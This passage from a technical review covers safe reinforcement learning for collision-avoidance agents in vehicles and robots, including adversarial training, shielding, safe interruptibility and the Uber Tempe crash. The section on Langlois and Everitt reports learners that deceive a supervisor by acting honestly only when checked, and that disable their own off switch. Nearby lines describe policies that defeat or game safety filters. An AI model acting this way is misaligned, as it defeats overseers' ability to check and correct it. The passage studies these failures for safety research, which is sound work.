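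One experiment tested three arbiters from 395 starting positions where the driving policy alone would have failed but the safety policy could cope. The opponent was a near-exact worst-case attacker, which could be calculated because the simulated car was so simple. An arbiter that relied on the learned estimate of V(s) kept the car safe in 94% of runs. One that simulated a single match between the safety policy and the learned attacker kept it safe in 99%, and one that checked every disturbance within the limit did so in 100%. The single match sometimes failed because the learned attacker was too weak. Of the situations where the safety policy would lose to the worst-case attacker, the simulated match wrongly showed 12% as safe, and in traffic the arbiter would fail to intervene in such cases.

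### Testing the agent outside its training limits

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used the single-match arbiter on real four-legged robots, whose motion is too complex for an exact solution. In training, the attacker could push the robot's body with a force of 50 newtons, and the robot failed if anything but its feet touched the ground. The arbiter checks each proposed action much as model predictive shielding does, but the attacker pushes the robot throughout the simulated plan.

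When people tugged at one of the robots, it stayed upright in 7 of 10 runs with this arbiter, 4 with an arbiter that used a critic, and none without protection. On rough ground, which training had not included, it stayed upright in all 10 runs with this arbiter and 5 with each alternative. Training with random pushes worked less well than training with an attacker. The resulting safety policy withstood no more than 43 newtons from one side, because random pushes seldom produced the worst combination.

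Nguyen and colleagues then trained a new attacker to defeat the finished system. The robot stayed upright in 3% of 1,000 simulated games, compared with at least 84% under random pushes. The safety policy alone survived 17% of the games against the same attacker, so at least some of the falls were avoidable. An agent that beats its training partner may still have weaknesses that another opponent can find.

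In traffic, the attacker's moves must be likely as well as physically possible, because almost any driver could swerve into the next lane at any moment but very few do. Engineers could cap the attacker's sideways acceleration at values from recorded lane changes, or reduce its reward for improbable moves. The collision-avoidance agent will learn to intervene whenever another car is near if the limit is too loose, and won't be ready for a driver who really does swerve if it is too tight.

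*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes another kind of limit on the attacker. The attacker acts inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and the simulation stops when a predicted situation is too unlike the training data. This prevents the attacker from winning through events that the model can't predict reliably. But real crashes may also be unlike the training data, so the rule could remove some of the emergencies that the agent most needs to train on.

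*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the game used in training to include the robot's changing uncertainty, so the safety policy can account for what the robot will learn during an encounter. *MAGICS* (2024) addresses the moving-target problem with a training method that provably converges, but only from a starting point close enough to a solution.

### Practising on real hardware

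In *SAFER*, Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) at Apple trained a collision-avoidance agent on real wheeled robots in an office, without simulation. A human operator took the place of the driving policy, sometimes following set routes and sometimes trying to crash.

The system projects the robot's current motion over the distance it needs to stop. If an obstacle lies within that distance, the robot brakes as hard as it can. If an obstacle lies within twice that distance, the learned agent corrects the operator's command, and a quick search compares 25 trajectories close to the correction. Otherwise the operator keeps control.

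The agent loses 35 points whenever the emergency brake comes on. It also loses points for driving slowly, departing from the operator's command and passing close to obstacles. The brake therefore supplies the warning that a collision would otherwise have to supply, and it does so more often. In an hour of driving with only the emergency brake, the robot braked 27 times and hit something 4 times. Srouji and colleagues compared five arrangements in a part of the office that the agent had not trained in:

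| Protection during one hour of driving | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – | 0.47 m/s |
| Emergency brake only | 4 | 27 | 0.31 m/s |
| Brake and conventional search | 2 | 7 | 0.44 m/s |
| Brake and learned agent | 3 | 8 | 0.53 m/s |
| Brake, learned agent and quick search | 1 | 3 | 0.51 m/s |

When the operator tried to crash for ten minutes, the full system had no collisions and 3 emergency stops, while the brake alone had 5 collisions and 19 stops. The reduction in braking is convincing, but the difference between one collision and two could easily be chance.

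An agent trained this way learns to avoid triggering the brake, which isn't quite the same as avoiding collisions, because it is penalised as much for a false alarm as for a real danger. It also gets no practice at what to do once it is too late to brake, which is when a car at high speed most needs to steer. The system treats every obstacle as stationary, so it doesn't predict where a person is walking. A brake that sometimes fails is acceptable on a robot moving at half a metre per second, which does little damage, but a car at 50 km/h has about 770 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram.

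### Learning from race cars

Racing continuously produces close encounters without anyone trying to crash. Sivashangaran and colleagues put 15 cars on a simulated track, all driven by a policy trained for racing, and trained another car to get past them. In one version it overtook them, and in the other it drove the wrong way round the track, towards them. The trained car sensed its surroundings with 170 distance measurements across the 90 degrees in front of it.

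The reward at each step was 5T², where *T* is the throttle, from 0 to 1. The researchers set no explicit penalty for a crash because they wanted to prevent excessive caution. But a crash ended the episode, so the car lost all the reward it could still have earned. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is up to 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500 points, at full throttle and 125 at half throttle.

The car also lost 2 points if its steering went from one extreme to the other in a single step. The simulator allows this because it calculates motion in separate steps, but real wheels can't turn instantly. A policy that exploits the flaw drives well in simulation and then weaves from side to side on real hardware. The penalty applies only when the steering is at its exact limit both times, so going from 90% left to 90% right isn't penalized. Limiting the steering speed in the simulator would be more thorough.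 An adversary can exploit such flaws too, and the agent would then learn to defend itself against attacks that can't happen in reality.

The researchers tested both policies on a one-tenth-scale car at a junction, which neither had encountered in training. Another car approached from the right, head-on or from the left. Each method had ten trials per direction, at 1 m/s:

| Method | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
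|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Trained by overtaking | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Trained against oncoming cars | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The figures show the number of collisions avoided. In the side approaches, the learned policies did better by one trial. The head-on difference was larger, at 3 successes versus 6, and it supports the idea that an agent should train on the kind of danger it will face, but it could easily be due to chance.

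The planner's simplified model of the car may have contributed more to its head-on failures than its computing time, which Sivashangaran and colleagues blame. The computing time was 13.2 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for the learned policies, but even if both cars were moving at 1 m/s, they would come less than 3 centimetres closer in that time. The tests also provide little evidence about driving at the limits of grip, which racing was supposed to teach, because at 1 m/s a turn with a radius of one metre requires a sideways acceleration of only 1 m/s².

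### How the reward shapes the manoeuvre

The racing reward favours steering past an obstacle at speed. The policy controls only the throttle and steering, and a car that has stopped for good gets no further reward, just like one that has crashed. The policy would need a brake and a different reward to learn that stopping is sometimes the best response.

A fixed collision penalty, like Behzadan and Munir's C, penalizes a scrape as much as a head-on crash. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road. If the agent brakes in a straight line, it will certainly hit the pedestrian at 20 km/h. If it swerves without braking, it has a 30% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 50 km/h and will otherwise miss. With a penalty of 1 per collision, the average penalty is 1 for braking and 0.3 for swerving, so the agent learns to swerve.

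A penalty based on severity reverses the decision. In the formula that Porav and Newman used, a pedestrian hit at 20 km/h has a 0.6% chance of dying, which rises to 8.3% at 50 km/h. Braking therefore carries a 0.6% risk of death and swerving a 2.5% risk, so the agent learns to brake. It would swerve only if doing so had less than about a 7% chance of hitting the pedestrian.

But a penalty based only on the risk of death is almost zero for slow collisions. At 10 km/h the probability of death is 0.25%, so the agent would accept more than 30 such collisions to avoid one at 50 km/h. Adding a fixed penalty for any contact would discourage this, though the designer then has to decide how many minor collisions are as bad as one serious one.

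The reward also has to cover what happens after the danger has passed. Nguyen and colleagues tested some safety policies trained only to avoid falling and others given simple rewards of +1 for a stable stance and −1 for a fall. On the real robot, both kinds overreacted and flipped it over almost immediately. The successful policy had to reach a stable stance without falling on the way, and its training measured how close it came to doing so. For a car, the equivalent would be to finish the manoeuvre under control and in a safe lane, so that avoiding one collision doesn't cause another.

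## What does the driving policy learn when it can be overridden?

A collision-avoidance agent changes the consequences of the driving policy's mistakes, and a policy trained with the agent active learns from those changed consequences. Suppose approaching a junction fast saves 2 seconds over approaching slowly, but in 20% of fast approaches a car pulls out and the agent brakes, which adds 3 seconds. On average, a fast approach still saves 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 seconds, so the policy learns to approach fast and leave the braking to the agent. The slow approach becomes the better choice only if each intervention carries a penalty, on top of the lost time, equivalent to more than 1.4/0.2 = 7 seconds.

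If the agent fails in 1% of its interventions, each fast approach carries a 0.2% risk of a crash, so a vehicle that makes ten a day would crash about once every 50 days.

A crash penalty may not prevent this. Suppose the penalty for a crash equals 100 seconds of delay, and every intervention is necessary. Without the agent, a fast approach would lose a net 18 seconds on average, and the policy would soon learn to slow down. With the agent, the expected crash penalty is only 0.2 seconds, so a fast approach still gains a net 1.2 seconds. A penalty above 10 seconds would discourage fast approaches without the agent, but with the agent it would have to exceed about 700 seconds.

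### Learning as if nobody will intervene

One response is to choose a learning algorithm that disregards interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this for robots that a person sometimes has to stop. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying a box falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes was the more important job.

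Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it finally learns. It should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does can depend on a small detail of the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both learn an action-value function, but they move their estimate of Q(s, a) towards different targets:

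- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) that any action a′ offers
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the vehicle actually takes next

If the driving policy approaches fast and the collision-avoidance agent then brakes, Sarsa's target includes the braking, so the delay lowers the value of the fast approach. Q-learning's target uses the best action available at that point, even if the collision-avoidance agent would never allow it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the one the vehicle carried out. They leave open whether methods that search for a policy directly, such as policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible too.

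The proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. If the collision-avoidance agent always brakes, the driving policy gets no data on what happens when it drives on, so its estimate for that action remains a guess. The proof therefore requires the probability of an interruption to stay below 1 during training and to approach 1 only gradually. In a car, the agent must then sometimes let the policy crash, which is acceptable only in simulation.

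### Why neither ignoring nor adapting is always right

Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to more algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They add one element to the usual reinforcement learning problem, the probability that the vehicle carries out action *a* in situation *s* when its policy is π, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. This model covers an agent that replaces single actions, a supervisor who inspects the whole policy, and a worn actuator that no longer carries out commands correctly.

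Several learners faced a task with a flawed reward. Doing the task as intended earned 0 points in a simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. If a learner chose reality, a supervisor first checked what the learner's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the task and the learner lost 3 points.

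| Learner | What it learned to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Choose reality and try to exploit the flaw, but the supervisor always stops it | −3 |
| Standard Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

Q-learning and the modified Sarsa ignored the supervisor. Standard Sarsa took later interventions into account, but not one that would change its current action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, learned to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring learners are arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

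A driving policy that ignores the collision-avoidance agent would likewise leave a visible record of interventions, while one that adapts to it might find situations where the agent's safety critic underestimates the risk and drive fast in them. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a learner found ways to defeat a learned filter on its actions.

But a learner that ignores every change to its actions can also fail to avoid things that make those actions unreliable. In one of two further tests, a learner crossing a grid could disable its own off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while standard Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A driving policy shouldn't learn to evade the collision-avoidance agent, but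 it should learn that worn brakes will slow the car less than commanded.

Designers can influence what the driving policy learns by choosing which action to record. If they record the policy's proposed action, as Recovery RL does, the collision-avoidance agent becomes part of the environment and even Q-learning adapts to it. The proofs apply to learners that store a separate value for every situation and action, so they are only a guide to how a neural network will behave.

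### When other vehicles learn from the interventions

A driving policy can also learn from interventions in other cars. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road. Each earns reward for making good time and loses some for being too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since the penalty for tailgating is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. When Adam later needs to slow down for snow, he can't do so safely.

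A collision-avoidance agent could create the same incentive if it brakes more gently when another car is close behind. The policy driving the car behind would learn to tailgate, even though that policy had never been overridden.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that making each learner safely interruptible on its own isn't enough when the learners see only their own actions. They delete every interrupted step from the training data, and prove that the remaining data follows the same probabilities as data from driving without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting data could introduce a bias. The proof also assumes that every learner can detect the interruptions. Developers can record them in a simulator, but on the road a driving policy can't tell whether the car ahead braked because of that car's driving policy or its collision-avoidance agent.

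### A driver trained with and without protection

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a driving policy can come to depend on a collision-avoidance agent. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a vehicle had to follow a curved road with pedestrians standing still at random places. The agent corrected only the steering and tried to keep the centre of the vehicle at least 4 metres from each pedestrian. The researchers trained one driving policy on an empty road, one with pedestrians, and one with pedestrians and the agent.

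The policy trained with pedestrians alone collected 30% less reward than the one on the empty road. Its collision rate in training fell from 80% of episodes to 47%. The policy trained with the agent collected about as much reward as the one on the empty road, and hit only three pedestrians during the whole of its training. Ferlez and colleagues put its advantage over the unprotected policy at 28%. (They are inconsistent about which policy that percentage is measured from, and about whether training lasted 6,000 episodes or 60,000.)

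The agent has been proven to prevent collisions, so the three that occurred need an explanation. The proof applies to the kinematic bicycle model, a simplified vehicle with one front wheel and one rear wheel, tyres that never slide sideways, and steering that reaches any angle instantly. CARLA simulates a car with more realistic dynamics, which may turn later or less sharply than the model predicts. A correction that is just large enough in the model can therefore be too small in CARLA. Ferlez and colleagues believe that this mismatch caused the three collisions, but they didn't test this. A collision is possible only when the centre of the vehicle is within 2.3 metres of a pedestrian, so the mismatch would have had to use up a margin of 1.7 metres.

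They then tested each policy with and without the agent, for 200 episodes each. The table shows how often the vehicle hit a pedestrian:

| Policy trained with | Agent off | Agent on |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians | 8.5% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and agent | 44% | 0% |

When tested without the collision-avoidance agent, the policy trained with it hit pedestrians five times as often as the policy trained without it. Because collisions didn't keep ending its training episodes, it had quickly learned to drive along the road but had learned less about avoiding pedestrians. When the researchers moved the pedestrians slightly, the collision rates without the agent rose to 60% and 34%, respectively.

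With the collision-avoidance agent on, the two policies did equally well, though no collisions in 200 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.5%. By this measure, training with the agent did not make driving less safe as long as the agent stayed on and worked.

Another drawback of the agent was more frequent kerb strikes. After 6,000 episodes of training, the policy hit the kerb in 30% of episodes with the agent and 8% without it. The agent steered away from pedestrians regardless of where the edge of the road was. Ferlez and colleagues also report more kerb strikes in testing. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the protected policy completed the whole track in every test, because hitting the kerb ends an episode.

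### Never switching the agent off

If the agent will always be present, a designer may not mind that the driving policy relies on it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this view mathematically. If the agent prevents every violation and intervenes only when it has to, a policy trained and deployed with it converges to the best performance that any safe policy could achieve, without needing a safety term in the reward.

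Two papers apply the same principle to learned agents. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots play a competitive game with the same agent active in training and in use, so that they learn tactics that don't trigger unnecessary interventions. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the task policy's reward, and trains the agent alongside that policy on stored experience. This includes old failures, so the agent doesn't forget them when the task policy changes.

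The proof depends on the agent being perfect. At the junction, a perfect agent would make the fast approach completely safe, so the policy would be right to learn to rely on it. With an agent that fails in 1% of interventions, the same training produces a policy that crashes once in every 500 fast approaches. A developer may also have measured the 1% while the policy still approached slowly, and the agent could fail more often at higher speeds.

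### Penalising interventions

The most direct remedy is to make the driving policy pay for each intervention. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this on a drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of the agent's correction, and tried four weights. The highest possible score was 250:

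| Training | Score with agent | Score without agent |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Agent, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Agent, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Agent, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Agent, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the drone flew well with the agent's protection but barely flew without it. With a penalty weight of 10, it flew equally well either way. The highest weight seems to have made the drone too cautious, although the scores with the agent differ by less than their usual variation of about 14 points. Larger penalties also made the flight smoother.

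The scores measure only how closely the drone followed its path, and there was no other traffic. Without the agent, every version still broke its safety limits at times, including those with the largest penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the agent, even after training with a penalty.

A penalty can discourage good driving because it also applies to false interventions. Suppose that overtaking a slow lorry is safe and saves 4 seconds, but half the time the agent intervenes needlessly, which adds a 1-second delay. Overtaking still saves 3.5 seconds on average. A penalty of 8 seconds per intervention, which is enough to prevent fast approaches at the junction, subtracts 4 seconds on average. Overtaking then scores half a second worse than staying behind the lorry, so the policy learns to stay behind.

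The policy may also learn to avoid the penalty without driving more safely. If it can predict when the agent will brake, it can propose the same hard braking a moment earlier. Interventions then fall to zero, but the vehicle still approaches the junction too fast. Developers who use a penalty should therefore also count how often the vehicle comes close to a collision or brakes hard, whether the policy or the agent commands the braking.

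### Training part of the time without the agent

Developers can instead switch the agent off in some training episodes, so that the driving policy experiences the full consequences of its mistakes. At the junction, with a crash penalty of 100 seconds, the fast approach stops being worthwhile once the agent is switched off for more than about 6% of approaches.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared two ways of removing an agent that vetoes unsafe actions. Their learners moved through six small grid worlds, some with moving robots to avoid, and could see only part of their surroundings. The agent protected them for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either removed it at once or let it act with a steadily falling probability. The table shows the average number of violations across 5,000 episodes:

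| Agent | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never present | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always present | 0 | 0 |

Gradual removal worked about a hundred times better than sudden removal, with only 27 violations. Even sudden removal worked better than never having an agent, probably because the protected learners had already learned to reach their goals. In CARLA, by contrast, protected training left the policy worse off without the agent. But Ferlez and colleagues never let their policy practise without the agent before the test, whereas the grid-world learners kept training after the agent was removed.

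As a side effect, the policy has to crash to learn, which restricts this method to simulation. The grid worlds also had few situations, so 27 violations could cover most of the dangerous ones. A driving policy would need many more violations, and if it handles most situations well, it will rarely encounter the ones where it still depends on the agent. The policy also shouldn't receive any signal of whether the agent is active, or it may learn to drive carefully only when the agent is off.

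### Copying the agent's corrections

The driving policy can also learn from each correction as an example of what it should have done. SafeDAgger worked this way, with a reference driver in place of the agent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a version for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm that can learn from another driver's actions stores the agent's safe action instead of the policy's unsafe one. This gives the policy the safe action immediately, so it doesn't have to crash first or infer the action from a penalty.

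But a correction shows the policy how to escape a dangerous situation, not how to avoid it. At the junction, the policy would learn to brake hard when a car pulls out, even though its mistake was approaching too fast a few seconds earlier. It would also copy the agent's false interventions and might start braking for shadows.

Copying can also make the agent less useful as a backup. Suppose the driving policy and the agent each mishandle 1% of dangerous situations. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in one in 10,000 of these situations. If the policy has learned its emergency responses from the agent, both may fail in the same situations, and they could fail together in as many as one in 100. Developers can reduce this risk by having the policy copy only corrections that a separate simulation has shown to be necessary, and by giving it other examples of how to handle the same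 emergencies.

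## How do the two agents, and several vehicles, avoid working against each other?

A driving policy and its collision-avoidance agent can each work as intended and still leave the vehicle stuck. Suppose a robot must reach a target directly behind a pillar. The driving policy steers it straight toward the target, but near the pillar the agent takes over and backs it away. Once the collision risk falls, the driving policy regains control and steers toward the pillar again.

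### Stuck at the boundary

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated robot kept retreating from danger and coming back, even after the policies had finished training. They call this the adversarial phenomenon. Lowering the risk threshold for returning control doesn't stop it, because the robot only retreats further before coming back. A car might similarly creep towards a parked lorry, brake, and creep forward again.

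Their method, TU-Recovery, trains the agent before the driving policy (TU stands for "task-unaware"):

1. A policy that acts at random explores the surroundings, and a safety critic learns from its collisions. The critic uses the same equation as Recovery RL.
2. The agent learns to choose low-risk actions. Its reward at each step is minus the critic's risk estimate.
3. The driving policy learns its task, with the agent intervening as in Recovery RL.

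The first two stages involve no task, so the same agent could protect policies with different goals. The critic estimates how dangerous an action would be if the robot moved at random afterwards. A competent policy would be safer than random movement, so the agent may take over further from the pillar than it needs to. Even so, this critic led to more reward and fewer violations than either a critic trained on the agent's own driving or a simple measure of distance to the nearest obstacle.

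To reduce the conflict, the researchers add an extra term to the driving policy's reward:

b = α f(Q(s, a)) (a · a_rec)

Here *a* is the driving policy's proposal, a_rec is the agent's, and α sets the size of the term. The function f rises smoothly from about 0 to 1 as the estimated risk Q increases, so the term matters only in risky situations. The dot product a · a_rec is positive if the two proposals point the same way, negative if they point in opposite directions, and zero if they are at right angles.

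Suppose the agent proposes to back away from the pillar at full speed, and α is 1. If f is 0.8 for driving forwards and 0.5 for the less risky retreat, the driving policy loses 0.8 points for a step forwards and gains 0.5 for a step back, a net loss of 0.3 points each time it goes back and forth. Moving sideways loses no points and leads around the pillar.

Wang, Yuan and Ren prove that if α is very large, the best single action in a risky situation is the agent's own. Their proof assumes that the measure of agreement is highest when the two actions are identical, which isn't true of the dot product. If the agent brakes at half force, for example, the driving policy gets twice as much reward for agreement by braking at full force as by copying the agent. Even perfect copying wouldn't end the deadlock, because the robot would still retreat near the pillar and advance everywhere else.

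During training, the average ratio of reward to violations was 1.32 without an agent, 2.56 with one, and about 2.67 with the extra reward as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent itself. The researchers then switched the agent off and tested what each driving policy had learned, using two versions of f:

| Training | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 22.1 | 15.8 |
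| Agent | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Agent and extra reward, first version | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Agent and extra reward, second version | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The extra reward taught the policy to avoid obstacles by itself, but slightly reduced its progress. This test can't show whether the reward prevents deadlocks, because the policy ran without a collision-avoidance agent to conflict with. The researchers didn't count deadlocks during training either.

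### Sharing information without losing the guarantee

An agent can also block the driving policy because it has too little information about the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent that detects obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a geometric algorithm with no learned parts. At a distance *x*, the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. More distant obstacles must therefore be taller to be sure of being detected, which limits how fast the vehicle can safely travel. If detection of an obstacle is certain only within 30 metres, a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay must stay below about 73 km/h to stop in time.

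The original agent, Perception Simplex, has no lane information, so it may stop for an obstacle that the vehicle would have passed safely. Synergistic Simplex gives the agent the lane boundaries that the driving policy detects. The agent then brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

Bansal and colleagues tested both versions in CARLA with stationary obstacles. To make the driving policy miss an obstacle, they replayed commands that it had given on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the policy alone crashed in all ten runs, and both versions of the agent stopped in time in all ten. The versions differed when the obstacle was in the next lane:

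| System | Collisions | Routes completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving policy alone | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Agent without lane information | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Agent with lane information | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The researchers ended a run whenever the agent brought the vehicle to a stop. Lane information therefore helped by preventing unnecessary stops, and made almost no difference to the time of a completed run. (The 15.3 seconds comes from a single run.)

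Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on unverified data, because an error in the data could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for data that is independent of what the agent is checking. They draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to the functions that depend on it. Lane detection qualifies because no path connects it to the driving policy's obstacle detection in either direction. A function that feeds obstacle detection doesn't qualify, because one fault there could both hide an obstacle from the driving policy and mislead the agent. They also exclude functions that depend on obstacle detection, because using their output would create a feedback loop.

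The guarantee covers only the case where the driving policy misses an obstacle and everything else works. The new link does not weaken this guarantee. The agent still stops in time if lane detection is correct, and neither version has a guarantee if it is wrong, because the vehicle might leave its lane anyway.

The risk when both functions fail can nevertheless rise considerably. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a dangerous action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error also misleads the agent. If both errors occur, the probability of a dangerous action is:

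- f₁ with the original agent
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the agent that uses lane information
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no agent

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but its size depends on the three values and on how often both errors occur together. In their tests, one neural network produced both the lane and the obstacle estimates from the same sensors, so a poor camera image could make both estimates less accurate.

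The design also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away. Releasing the throttle might be a reasonable response to a parked car in the next lane, but not to a cyclist about to swerve out of that lane.

The agent can also send information to the driving policy. It can veto an unsafe plan, report the obstacle and brake only if the next plan is unsafe too. In a separate test of this arrangement in nuPlan, the vehicle got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner changed lanes before the vehicle was close enough to the obstacle for the agent to brake. But Bansal and colleagues give no results for the same planner without the agent's messages, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

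### Detecting danger is not enough

The agent can detect a danger and still fail to prevent a collision if the arbiter rejects its proposal. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several agents protecting the same frozen driving policy. In one simulated encounter, animals crossed the road, and an agent using the RSS distance rule requested braking. The arbiter kept the driving policy's plan because it had a higher score. The vehicle braked later but still hit the animals.

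The arbiter accepted a correction only if it scored higher than the driving policy's plan. The score, from 0 to 1, was a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5) and lane keeping (2). The arbiter's check rejected outright any plan predicted to end in a collision within a short period, but otherwise progress could offset a low score for time to collision. For example, a driving policy's plan that makes full progress but comes too close to another vehicle scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A plan to stop scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, which is the same, so the driving policy keeps control.

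This rule may partly explain why the RSS agent did badly overall. On 160 test routes, the driving policy successfully completed 63.8% by itself and 55.6% with the RSS agent. It completed 83.8% with *AutoAgent0*'s own agent, which doesn't have to outscore the driving policy.

That agent checks each proposed trajectory against a separately constructed view of the scene. If no proposal passes, an AI model that interprets images and text chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or going around the obstacle. Ordinary software calculates a trajectory for that manoeuvre and checks it by the same rules. If it fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. After three failed attempts, the vehicle brakes.

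On the full set of 200 routes, the agent raised the success rates of three driving policies from 32.0% to 69.0%, from 63.4% to 83.4%, and from 85.0% to 90.3%. The researchers also added its parts one at a time to the second of these policies:

| Agent | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Checks trajectories and brakes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Same, with better scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 |
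| Same, with recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Checking and braking prevented most of the collisions but left more routes unfinished. The recovery manoeuvres got many of the stopped vehicles moving again, but there were nearly three times as many collisions as with braking alone. On a subset of 34 routes, making the check stricter by raising the minimum score from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated collisions, but the number of routes that ran out of time rose from 2 to 12.

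With three attempts, the model succeeded on 83.4% of routes when it was told why a manoeuvre had failed, and on 77.3% when it wasn't. But its median response time was 4.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres. The model can therefore help a stationary vehicle get moving, but is far too slow to choose an emergency swerve.

In a second set of simulated tests, the same driving policy's success rate rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, while its comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

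### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo XC90, came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

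Uber switched off one of the car's two braking systems for two reasons. Its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each could have misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake controller also had no rule for choosing between their commands if both systems tried to brake.

As a further safeguard against false alarms, Uber's software held back braking for one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the danger, or until the human operator took over. The operator was supposed to be watching the road but was looking at a phone.

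| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–1.5 s | About 71 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly, and the software discards her previous movements each time |
| 1.2 s | 69 km/h | The software recognises the emergency and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | 64 km/h | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the software starts to slow the car |
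| 0 s | 63 km/h | The car hits Herzberg |

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 23 metres away. If it had braked at 8 m/s², slightly harder than Uber allowed its software to brake, after a delay of only 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h. By the formula that Porav and Newman used, this would have reduced her probability of dying from 22% to about 1%. The delay was only part of the problem, because the software had detected her more than four seconds earlier, when the car still had ample room to stop, but had failed to predict that she would cross its path.

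Volvo later simulated how its emergency braking would have responded, with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations strongly suggest that the disabled system would have helped, although its manufacturer ran them and they don't show how often it would have braked unnecessarily during Uber's other tests. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and removed the one-second delay.

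### Two correct evasions can collide

Even if each vehicle has resolved the conflict between its own two agents, its evasive manoeuvre may conflict with another vehicle's. Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing without signals at right angles to each other, both at 10 m/s. Each car is 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. Each is 20 metres from the area where their paths overlap, so both would arrive in 2 seconds.

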